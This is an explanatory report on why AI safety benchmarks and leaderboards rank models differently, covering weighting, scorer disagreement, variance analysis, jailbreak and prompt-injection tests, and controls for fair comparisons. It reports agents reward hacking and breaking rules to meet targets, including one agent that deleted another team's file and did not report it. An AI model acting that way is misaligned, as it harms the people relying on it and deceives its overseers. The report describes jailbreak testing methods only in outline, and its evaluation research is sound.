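| Model | Jailbreaks | Hidden instructions | Index with w = 0.7 | Index with w = 0.5 | Index with w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 40% | 15.5% | 22.5% | 29.5% |
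| Y | 18% | 22% | 19.2% | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| Z | 40% | 8% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 17.6% |

Each model ranks safest under one of the three weightings. X ranks safest if jailbreaks carry more than about 58% of the weight, and Z does if they carry less than about 39%. Between those values, Y ranks safest, even though it is not the safest on either test. The choice of weights affects which model ranks safest only because no model has the lowest rate on both tests.

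When safety tests are averaged with equal weights, the tests with the widest spread of scores have the most influence. If unsafe rates range from 1% to 3% on one test and from 10% to 70% on another, a simple average will follow the second test almost exactly. Rescaling both tests to the same spread, as Ren and colleagues did for their capability score, fixes this, but a 2-point gap on the first test then counts as much as a 60-point gap on the second.

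### Twelve models on four agent tests

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four safety tests for agents. Wang and colleagues also used three of these tests: AgentHarm, which covers harmful tasks, and AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which cover hidden instructions. The fourth, ODCV-Bench, gives an agent a performance target and measures how often the agent breaks ethical or legal rules to reach it. The table gives unsafe rates for six of the 12 models.

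| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench but tied for last on AgentDojo. Llama 4 Maverick had by far the highest rate on InjecAgent and the second-lowest on ODCV-Bench.

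Li and colleagues summarised the agreement with Kendall's W. To calculate it, add up each model's ranks across the tests. If the tests agree, the totals are far apart, because one model collects all the first places and another all the last. If they disagree, the totals bunch together. For m tests and n models, without ties:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Unrelated rankings still agree a little by chance, with an average W of 1/m, or 0.25 for four tests.

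For the 11 models with complete results, Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10. Unrelated rankings would produce at least that much agreement 94% of the time. Recalculating W from the published rates, with the usual correction for ties, gives about 0.19, also below 0.25. No two tests were significantly correlated after a correction for the number of pairs. The pair closest to significance was AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, with a rank correlation of −0.53, so models that resisted hidden instructions better in AgentDojo tended to break more rules in ODCV-Bench.

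An index built from these tests would depend heavily on AgentDojo. A simple average of the four rates puts Qwen 3.5 Plus first among the 11 models and Claude Opus 4.6 fourth. Without AgentDojo, Opus 4.6 comes first and Qwen 3.5 Plus fifth.

The AgentDojo results are also the hardest to explain. Three leading models had a 100% unsafe rate on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent, though both tests use hidden instructions. Li and colleagues consider the 100% rates genuine because, they argue, very capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's. They also found that the models' rankings were similar across four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But a fault in the set-up or scoring that affected every workplace would also produce similar rankings.

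Without AgentDojo, W for the other three tests is about 0.57, compared with 0.33 for three unrelated rankings. The difference is not quite significant (p ≈ 0.07), and much of the agreement comes from Grok 4.20 ranking last on all three. InjecAgent contributes little else, because ten of the 12 models scored zero on it. The study therefore shows that a single test can rearrange a ranking, but it is weaker evidence that agent safety tests generally rank models differently.

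### The same answers under five scorers

A benchmark consists of a set of prompts and a scorer, which is a judge model with its own instructions and threshold. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) separated the two by testing 13 open-weight models with every combination of prompt set and scorer from five benchmarks. The harm categories in all five come from AI companies' usage policies. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers.

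The scorers disagreed widely about the answers to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer taken from | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer requires specific harmful details. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that, across their whole study, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points against 9.9). This held for eight of the 13 models, and they call the result suggestive because their sample is small.

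The rankings changed too, mostly in the middle. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models under every combination that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared, and two models whose refusals had been removed always ranked among the four least safe. Meditron3, a Llama-based medical model, moved across six places, and a finance model from WiroAI moved across nine.

Some of this pattern follows from ranking itself, because a model at the end of a ranking can move in only one direction. The models without refusals were also far less safe than most of the others, so any reasonable scorer would tell them apart. Buyers usually choose between models with much closer scores, which are the most likely to switch ranks.

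Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked whether the benchmarks rank models similarly on particular harms. If a set of fraud prompts measures a model's behaviour on fraud, its ranking should resemble other benchmarks' fraud rankings more than it resembles the same benchmark's rankings for other harms. This was true for four of the ten harms: fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm. The difference was less than 0.01 for adult content, physical harm and economic harm.

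| Harm | Correlation for the same harm in different benchmarks | Correlation with other harms in the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The benchmarks rank models similarly on fraud and malware, but almost as similarly on all other harms. Models that help with fraud usually help with other harms too, so a separate fraud score adds little information. The models without refusals probably raise all these correlations, because they score badly on most harms.

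For privacy, a model's rank depends mainly on the benchmark. The scorers disagreed most about borderline prompts, such as a question about how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, others only step-by-step help. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched harms by their labels, so two "privacy" categories may also contain quite different prompts.

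### What a benchmark's share of the variance means

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much of the variance in 60,112 safe-or-unsafe results came from the model, the benchmark and the scaffold, which is software that takes a model through a task in several steps. Six leading models answered questions about social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy and when to refuse, both directly and through three scaffolds.

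| Source of variation | Share of variance | Approximate spread |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% | 17 points |
| Model and benchmark in combination | 1.9% | 6 points |
| Model | 1.5% | 5 points |
| Scaffold | 0.5% | 3 points |
| Variation not explained by these factors or their pairs | 77.6% | |

The last column is our own conversion of each share into a standard deviation, based on an overall safe rate of about 74%. Combinations that involve the scaffold account for another 2%.

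These figures replace the ones on the study's earlier dashboard, also called *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which gave 19.3% for the benchmark and 8.1% for the model. The paper excludes 2,696 of the dashboard's 62,808 results, mostly because a different version of Gemini had answered the sycophancy questions.

The benchmark's 15.1% share of the variance mostly reflects differences in difficulty, so comparing it with the model's 1.5% doesn't show that the choice of benchmark matters ten times as much as the choice of model. When asked directly, the models gave safe answers to 90.8% of the bias questions and only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. Suppose two models score 90% and 80% on an easy test, and 40% and 30% on a hard one. The benchmark accounts for nearly all the variance, yet the same model leads by 10 points on both.

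Rankings change only if the gaps between models differ from benchmark to benchmark, and the second row of the table measures those differences. That row's share is slightly larger than the model's own share, so the ranking of these six models depends on the benchmark, but far less than one might infer from the 15.1%.

The choice of model can also explain a small share of the variance even when the gap between models is large. Each result is either safe or unsafe, so individual results vary a great deal even when a model's rate is fixed. If one model gives safe answers 90% of the time and another 70%, the variance between the models is 0.01 and the total variance is 0.16. The choice of model then explains only 6% of the variance, although the second model is unsafe three times as often as the first. The share also depends on which models are tested, and adding some that score much worse would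 probably raise it.

To find out whether an overall average would hold up on other tests, Gringras calculated a generalisability coefficient:

G = variance of true averages / (variance of true averages + error from the choice of tests and scaffolds)

G would be 1 if a model's average did not depend on which tests and scaffolds went into it. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the average could be nearly useless or very reliable. The interval is wide because only five models had complete results. Leaving out sycophancy raised the estimate to 0.58. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as finding almost no generalisability, but Gringras concludes in the current version only that the data cannot settle the question, and therefore recommends publishing separate results for each benchmark and scaffold instead of a single index.

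### Question formats, question writers and judges

Even one benchmark can produce different rankings. Gringras gave five models 70 sycophancy questions in two formats, multiple-choice and open-ended. The table gives the share of answers that did not simply go along with the user's opinion.

| Model | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
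| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 swap ranks between the open-ended and multiple-choice formats. The difference in scoring may also contribute, because a judge model scored the open-ended answers while a program read off the multiple-choice ones. The ranking also depends on which questions are selected. In the main study, which used 500 multiple-choice sycophancy questions, Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5%.

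Scaffolds can have a similar effect. One splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and combines the answers. It lowered Opus 4.6's score on the 500 questions by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions, and Gringras warns that this may have helped or hurt Opus 4.6. To detect such an effect, testers need questions written by several model families, and every family must answer all of them. Suppose family A's models have an unsafe rate of 12% on A's questions and 20% on B's, while family B's models have an unsafe rate of 18% on A's questions and 22% on B's. Both families do better on A's questions, so those questions may be easier. But the unsafe rate on them is 8 points lower for A's models and only 4 points lower for B's, which suggests that models do better on questions from their own family.

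Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, varied both the questioner and the judge. In their tool, SimpleAudit, an auditor model plays a user and makes up questions from a set of scenarios, and a judge model scores the conversation. They measured each role's effect by partial η², which compares the variance a factor explains with the variance no factor explains. The values were 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. They are not shares of one total, so they need not add to 1.

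Gautam and colleagues argue that much of the judge's effect cancels out when the same judge scores both models, but that the auditor's effect does not. Their strongest auditor, GPT-5, lowered even the safe models' scores so far that most of the differences between models disappeared, which makes an auditor like that useful for finding failures but poor for ranking models.

A separate test compared Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 models on English and Norwegian scenarios. On a scale where 100 is safest, Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model averaged 84 in English and Gemma's averaged 22. In Norwegian, they averaged 60 and 44, so Qwen's lead was 62 points in English and 16 in Norwegian.

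Gautam and colleagues decline to say which family is safer, because a different judge or set of scenarios would shift the scores. The judge was itself a Qwen model, so it may have been biased towards Qwen's answers. A constant bias would not explain why the lead was so much larger in English, but the English and Norwegian scenarios also covered partly different subjects, so the difference may not be due to language.

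Even within a single set of scores, the ranking can depend on whether testers compare averages or count the worst failures. Gautam and colleagues also compared Gemma with a model called Borealis. On scenarios about the Norwegian language, the 27-billion-parameter version of Borealis had a better average than Gemma (by 1.6 points) but more critical failures (by 3.8 points). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

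### When tests ought to disagree

One reply is that tests of different things should rank models differently. A model has to identify harm to refuse a harmful request, whereas resisting a hidden instruction depends on detecting that the instruction did not come from the user. A model can be good at one and bad at the other, just as the models in Wang and colleagues' study ranked differently on different agent tests. Li and colleagues also suggest that their four benchmarks may measure independent aspects of safety.

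This is a good reply for product claims. A company whose agent reads email from strangers should care most about hidden instructions, while one that runs a public chatbot should care more about harmful requests. Each can use the test closest to its own risk and ignore the overall ranking.

The reply does not explain why tests of supposedly the same thing disagree. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both use hidden instructions, the privacy categories share a label, and the five scorers judged identical answers. The tests either use different definitions of the harm or measure it badly, and readers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

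Ranking models by overall safety also requires deciding how much each aspect of safety matters, unless one model does at least as well as the other on every test. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same rates on three tests, and Opus 4.6 had a lower rate on ODCV-Bench (12% against 45%), so no set of weights would put Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead. The order of Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, however, depends on how much weight AgentDojo gets. If the other three tests share the remaining weight equally, Opus 4.6 leads only when AgentDojo counts for less than about 13% of the total.

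## What do published safety leaderboards report, and what do they leave out?

Readers can account for the effects of roster, access and weighting only if a leaderboard's operator publishes the details. Operators differ widely in how much they disclose.

Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan run two of the newest public leaderboards. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, launched another in July 2026, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains its method. HELM Safety, an older collection of tests from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, includes XSTest and Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models.

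A dash in the table marks a detail that the table does not cover, although the operator may publish it.

| | Artificial Analysis | Gray Swan | FAR.AI | HELM Safety | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 56 | 78 | 4, plus 3 earlier versions | 81 | Grades companies |
| Developers | – | – | 4 | – | 9 |
| Models per developer | – | – | 1 or 2 | – | Not applicable |
| Prompts per test | – | 25 scenarios (reward hacking) | 360 | 450 (XSTest), 100 (SimpleSafetyTests) | Not applicable |
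| Intervals | – | Yes (reward hacking) | Yes | – | – |
| Choice of roster | – | New releases | Latest flagship models | – | – |
| Access to closed models | Developers' own services | – | Developers' own services | – | Not applicable |
| Access to open-weight models | Local, no safety classifiers | – | None tested | – | Not applicable |
| Over-refusal | Yes | – | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Size, date or capability | Capability | Date and capability | Testing dates | – | Not applicable |
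| Item-level data | – | No, prompts are private | No, fuller report on request | Yes | – |

### Refusals by the model and by the service

Artificial Analysis tests closed models with their developers' filters and open-weight models without any, so its main ranking mixes the effects of trained refusals and system-level safeguards. A separate chart covers only open-weight models, which all ran under the same conditions, and the index's launch article distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the developer's service.

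A breakdown of refusals by filter and model narrows the range of possible explanations, but it isn't enough to calculate how often the model would refuse without the filter. Suppose a service turns down 95 of 100 harmful requests, with 40 blocked by a filter before they reach the model and 55 refused by the model itself. Without the filter, the model might have refused all of those 40 or none of them, so its own refusal rate could be anywhere from 55% to 95%. An open-weight model that refuses 70% of the same requests could therefore have better or worse safety training than the service's model.

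The index combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, and gives more weight to the first. The size of that extra weight can determine how the models rank. In this invented example, the score is an ordinary weighted average.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score with 60% weight on refusals | Score with 80% weight on refusals |
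|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 99% | 50% | 79.4 | 89.2 |
| Q | 80% | 95% | 86.0 | 83.0 |

Q leads under one weighting and P under the other. A buyer who has both rates can choose a different weighting, which is a good reason to publish them separately.

Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It excludes bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right response depends more on judgment or context. Leaving these out should reduce disagreements like the ones Khan and Hadfield-Menell found between scorers of privacy prompts, but it also means that a high score doesn't show how safely a model handles those subjects.

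One of the index's five tests is adapted from *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), which is built from 500 adversarial prompts written by experts. Scale AI, the company behind FORTRESS, pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one and keeps some prompts private so that developers cannot train on them.

The index also has charts of safety against general intelligence, so readers can compare models of similar capability. An older project took a different approach to capability. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, ranked 26 models from 14 organisations by a single score for safety (x) and capability (y), both on a scale from 0 to 1:

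score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²)/2)

The formula favors models whose safety and capability scores are balanced. Two models can both average 0.6, but one with 0.6 on each scale gets 0.60, while one with perfect safety and a capability of 0.2 gets 0.43. A less safe model can also outrank a safer one by being more capable. A model with a safety score of 0.6 and a capability score of 0.9 gets 0.71, while one with 0.8 for safety and 0.5 for capability gets 0.62. The project's separate plot of safety against capability is therefore more useful for comparing safety than its overall ranking.

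Artificial Analysis developed the risk categories behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both build models. About two dozen other organisations supported the work, including Gray Swan, Scale AI and several smaller model developers. Some of the companies that helped define the risks have a commercial interest in the results, though this doesn't show that the index favours anyone.

### Different rosters on one tracker

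Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models and has 17 benchmarks, but most models lack results for some of them. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models, and its reward hacking test covers 20. Among the newest reports, GPT-6.2 Astra's has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon's has eight. Averaging each model's available results would therefore compare models on different sets of tests. Gray Swan avoids this problem on its tracker's front page by showing each benchmark separately.

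The number of attempts in a test also affects how large a gap looks. The chemical misuse figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, 1.4% and 5.7%, are the chances that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 15 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

GPT-6.2 Astra: 1 − 0.986¹⁵ ≈ 19%

Gemini 4 Neon: 1 − 0.943¹⁵ ≈ 59%

The same two models are then 40 points apart instead of four. Real attackers learn from failed attempts, so the true figures could be higher. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found that misuse safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

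Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models without knowing which model they are attacking, so a model's reputation can't affect how they treat it. But the results depend on who takes part. In contest figures covering 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model, so a few more skilled attackers could change the break rates considerably.

Gray Swan, an AI security company (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*), has several commercial interests in this field. Its relaunched contest offers $300,000 in prizes. According to Faisal, it sells private evaluations to AI developers, but pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It is also working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks.

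Despite the partnership, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's November contest, with 11.4% of attacks on it succeeding. Gray Swan's own safety product, Cygnet, creates a more difficult conflict of interest. On 2 December, Gray Swan added prompt-injection results for what appears to be a version of Nemotron protected by Cygnet. A poor score for the unprotected model and a good score for the protected version would both help Gray Swan sell Cygnet.

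### "Open Models Faring Worst"

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) also states in its full headline that open models fared worst. The article is about models acting as agents, so the reward-hacking test is a natural place to check this claim.

Faisal reports results from Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, which means cheating on a task, for example by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary to reach the goal. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

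| Models | Weights | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The two models that cheated most are both closed, so the headline is wrong about individual models on this test, but it is more accurate about averages. The four open-weight models must average at least 23.5% (three at 16.6% and one at 44.1%), which is worse than most of the closed models. Nemotron's results also fit the headline. It did worst in the November contest, and hidden-instruction attacks against it had a 94.3% success rate, apparently counting any success within 15 attempts.

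Four models are very few for a claim about open-weight models in general. If their rates vary like a typical random sample, their 27.5-point range implies a standard deviation of about 13 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average rate of open-weight models would then be about ±21 points.

The gaps among closed models are also larger than any plausible effect of closed weights. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated at least 43 points more often than any of its Gemini 4 models, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. The developer and the type of weights stayed the same in both cases, so something else that changed between versions made a large difference. The least dishonest open-weight model, at 16.6%, falls within the range of the Gemini 4 models.

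Gray Swan would need to compare open and closed models of similar capability and age to support a claim about the effect of open weights. Its tracker includes capability scores from Artificial Analysis, so readers can look for close matches, but they will not find many because this test includes only four open-weight models.

Some differences between closed models are uncertain too. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The best of the Gemini 4 models, Gemini 4 Neon, has a rate of 8.0%. If that rate comes from a similar amount of data, the 95% interval for the gap between Neon and Opus 5.5 would run from about −2 to +10 points, which includes zero. Comparing the two models scenario by scenario might narrow the interval. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is nearly 47 points, far too large to be due to chance in the runs.

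### One current model from each developer

For FAR.AI's leaderboard, testers combined publicly known jailbreak techniques in 1,500 ways, 1,000 of them chosen at random and 500 by an experienced attacker. They tried these jailbreaks on requests for help in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking. A jailbreak counted as "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area. To save money, the testers first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per area, then on 24, and ran the full set only if it had worked on at least half the requests in both rounds.

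| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 |

Timm and colleagues report 95% Wilson intervals, which work well for rates near zero. For the random jailbreaks, the intervals are 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok, 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini, and 0% to 0.4% for the other two models. The jailbreaks chosen by the expert ranked the models in the same order, so the ranking does not depend on one person's choice of attacks. Across the two weaker models and five areas, the success rates from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93.

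The intervals describe how other random combinations of the same techniques would perform. They are too narrow for a claim about jailbreaks in general, because the 1,000 combinations use only 23 basic strategies, with about 43 combinations per strategy. If results within a strategy had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 combinations would provide only as much information about new strategies as roughly 190 independent jailbreaks. The upper limit for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would then be about 2% instead of 0.4%. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, and it states that passing its test does not guarantee security.

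None of these intervals accounts for differences between models from the same developer. The leaderboard includes only one current model from each developer, so it cannot separate the developer's effect from the model's. Timm and colleagues partly address this by testing earlier models from three of the four developers. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, but many for Grok 4.3.

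In each of those three pairs, either both models had universal jailbreaks or neither did. Across all seven models, four had none and three had some. If the developer made no difference, the chance of all three pairs matching would be about 9% (3 of the 35 possible arrangements). This is modest evidence that developers differ, and it applies to whole systems, since every model ran behind its developer's filters. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, of which training is only one part.

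Progress can also be uneven within a model family. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four areas.

The testing conditions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* were not quite identical, although the paper describes them that way. The first screening of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a medium reasoning level, while Gemini and Grok ran at a high one. Timm and colleagues argue that more reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference worked against the two models that did best. Limits on answer length also varied, but probably affected fewer than 0.1% of answers.

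Errors by the judge matter more. Staff at FAR.AI labelled 600 responses by hand and found that the automated judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. If those rates applied evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%:

0.98 × 76.4% + 0.02 × 2.3% ≈ 75%

In biology, the judge missed 33% of successes. If it missed that share for every jailbreak, none could have a measured success rate above 67%, yet ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 reached 75%, so the error rate must vary between jailbreaks. The published counts are still probably too low, and counts for biology are not comparable with counts for hacking, where the judge missed only 11.4% of successes.

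The labelled responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and three older models, so the staff did not check the judge on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5. A moderate difference in the judge's error rates between models could not explain a gap between zero and 385, but it could matter for two models with similar counts.

FAR.AI's method also has no test for over-refusal, so blocking students' harmless questions about chemistry would not hurt a developer's result.

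### Private prompts or public answers

HELM Safety discloses more about individual answers than the other four leaderboards. For XSTest, it publishes the responses of 81 models to each of 450 prompts. Outsiders can use this data to compare two models prompt by prompt, account for groups of similar prompts and check the scoring.

They can also estimate how hard each prompt is. Stanford AIMS Lab fitted a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing:

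probability of a correct response = σ(θ − z)

θ is a model's ability, z is a prompt's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%, and when ability is two units higher, it is 88%. The lab fitted the formula to 80% of the responses and used it to predict the rest, with an AUROC of 0.90. This method can put models on one scale even if they answered different prompts, which would help with incomplete tables like Gray Swan's.

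The formula represents each model's ability with a single number, θ, but XSTest measures two abilities, refusing dangerous prompts and answering harmless ones. A very cautious model will do well on the first and badly on the second, so no single value of θ can describe both. Much of the formula's accuracy may come from some prompts being easy for nearly every model.

The AIMS Lab marks XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests, whose prompts are public, as saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the best models. Developers may have trained on the prompts, or the models may really have improved. SimpleSafetyTests has only 100 prompts, so even a perfect score is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. HELM Safety runs the models without a system prompt (the standing instructions that most products add), while SimpleSafetyTests used two system-prompt conditions.

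Gray Swan keeps its prompts private so that they stay out of training data, but it publishes free results for each model and environment. Outsiders can reanalyse the rates but cannot judge whether a prompt was a fair test of the harm. Under Libra-Leaderboard's policy, its operators test models each quarter on a new selection from 57 datasets and release all the prompts from the previous round. Outsiders can then check old results, and developers have less chance to train on the current test.

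Judge models also need outside checks. MLCommons set a good example by funding Messing's study, which exposed a weakness in its own AILuminate benchmark.

### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

A more systematic approach is to list the ways a benchmark can fail and check what its designers have done about each. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* does this with 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations. One failure mode might be that developers train on the test prompts, which designers could mitigate by keeping some prompts secret.

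BenchRisk rates 26 benchmarks on seven items, each from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a more reliable benchmark. The benchmarks' average scores range from 0.115 to 0.706, with a median of about 0.36, and only two are above 0.5. A low score means that users have less protection if something has gone wrong with a benchmark, but it does not prove that the benchmark's results are wrong.

The benchmarks are listed by code instead of name, so readers cannot use the public scores to choose between them or to see whether any of the leaderboards above did well. The average also weights all seven items equally, so a benchmark with one fatal flaw could still get a respectable score.

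### Grading companies instead of models

The Future of Life Institute assesses developers directly. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that a panel of seven experts graded nine companies for the institute's summer 2026 index, considering matters such as transparency, safety frameworks and governance. The panel ranked Anthropic first overall and in five of the six areas, but criticised it for "questionable military engagements".

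These grades have an advantage over average unsafe rates because they do not depend on whether testers included a small or old model. They also cover decisions that prompts cannot measure, such as what a company promises to do before it releases a dangerous model. But they depend on the experts' judgment and the evidence available to them. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, so its interest is in policy rather than sales, and its criteria reflect that purpose.

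A high grade is not evidence that a company's models have low unsafe rates. A company could improve its grade by publishing a better safety framework without changing any of its models, and a secretive company could get a low grade even if its models rarely do anything harmful.

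## Which controls would make a comparison credible?

The right controls depend on the claim. A buyer choosing between two products should test them as customers receive them and adjust for very little. Someone who wants to know which developer trains safer models needs comparable models, tested the same way.

### Controls for each claim

| | Product claim | Developer claim | Model-type claim |
|---|---|---|---|
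| Example | This chatbot, as sold, is safer than that one | This developer's training makes models safer than that one's | Closed models are safer than open-weight ones |
| Models to test | The versions on offer | Several per developer, overlapping in size and date | Both types, from many developers |
| System-level safeguards | On | Off for every model | On or off, depending on the exact claim |
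| Adjust for | Nothing about the model | Size and release date | Size, release date and developer |
| Do not adjust for | Size, date or capability | Anything that safety training changes | Anything that closing the weights changes |
| Main limit on precision | Number of prompts, and the judge | Number of models | Number of developers |

If one product is safer than another because it is newer, it is still safer, so a buyer has no reason to adjust for release date. The useful adjustment is to make the mix of prompts roughly match the buyer's own use.

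When comparing closed-weight and open-weight models, testers should leave filters on if the claim is about which way of releasing models is safer, and turn them off if it is about trained refusals. Filters belong in the first comparison because a developer can enforce them only while it keeps the weights to itself, so the protection they provide is one of the effects of keeping a model closed.

Developers that release both closed and open-weight models are especially informative, because their models can be compared with the developer held fixed. In Nakao and Takemoto's hospital-robot study, Google's closed Gemini models had a much lower average violation rate than its open-weight Gemma models. But the Gemma models are probably much smaller, and Google does not publish Gemini's sizes, so nobody outside the company can adjust precisely for the difference.

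### When adjusting misleads

Suppose developer A releases only large models because it cannot make small ones safe enough. Its models have an unsafe rate of 10%. Developer B's large models also have a rate of 10%, but B releases just as many small models, with a rate of 40%, so its average is 25%. Adjusting for size removes the whole 15-point gap, which is correct for comparing their large models. But A's decision to hold back unsafe models is a real safety measure, and a comparison of all released models should count it. That comparison should not adjust for size, because size is a mediator of the decision's effect on the unsafe rate.

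Capability can be a mediator too. Suppose safety training lowers a model's unsafe rate by 8 points directly. It also teaches the model to understand disguised requests, which raises its capability score by 5 points, and each of those points lowers the unsafe rate by another 0.8:

total effect = −8 + 5 × (−0.8) = −12 points

A comparison of equally capable models would show only the 8-point benefit. It can also overstate the benefit. If the training lowered the capability score by 5 points instead, its total effect would be −8 + 4 = −4 points, but the comparison would still show an 8-point benefit, twice what users get.

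Adjusting for a mediator can also create collider bias. Capability depends on the quality of a developer's data as well as training. If two models are equally capable and only one had the training that raises capability, the other probably had better data. If better data also make models safer, the comparison will understate the training's effect on safety.

Analysts can often avoid this problem for open-weight models. Many developers publish the base model as well as the finished one, so analysts can adjust for the base model's capability, which later safety training cannot have changed. For closed models, they can report the gap both with and without adjusting for capability.

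Adjustment fails in a different way when the developers' models do not overlap in size. Suppose A's only models have 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, with unsafe rates of 80% and 67%, while all of B's have about 1,000 billion and a rate of 33%. The odds of an unsafe answer from A's models halve, from 4 to 2, with a tenfold increase in size. If they halved again with each further tenfold increase, a model from A with 1,000 billion parameters would have odds of 0.5, or a rate of 33%, the same as B's. If increases beyond 10 billion made no difference, A's rate would stay at 67% and B's would be 34 points lower.

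The data provide no evidence for either assumption, and adding more prompts would not change that. A regression would still produce an estimate and a standard error, but both would depend on the straight line continuing. Analysts should therefore plot each developer's models by size and date before fitting anything, and limit the comparison to the range where both developers have models. The conclusion then applies only to models in that range.

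### Controls in the design

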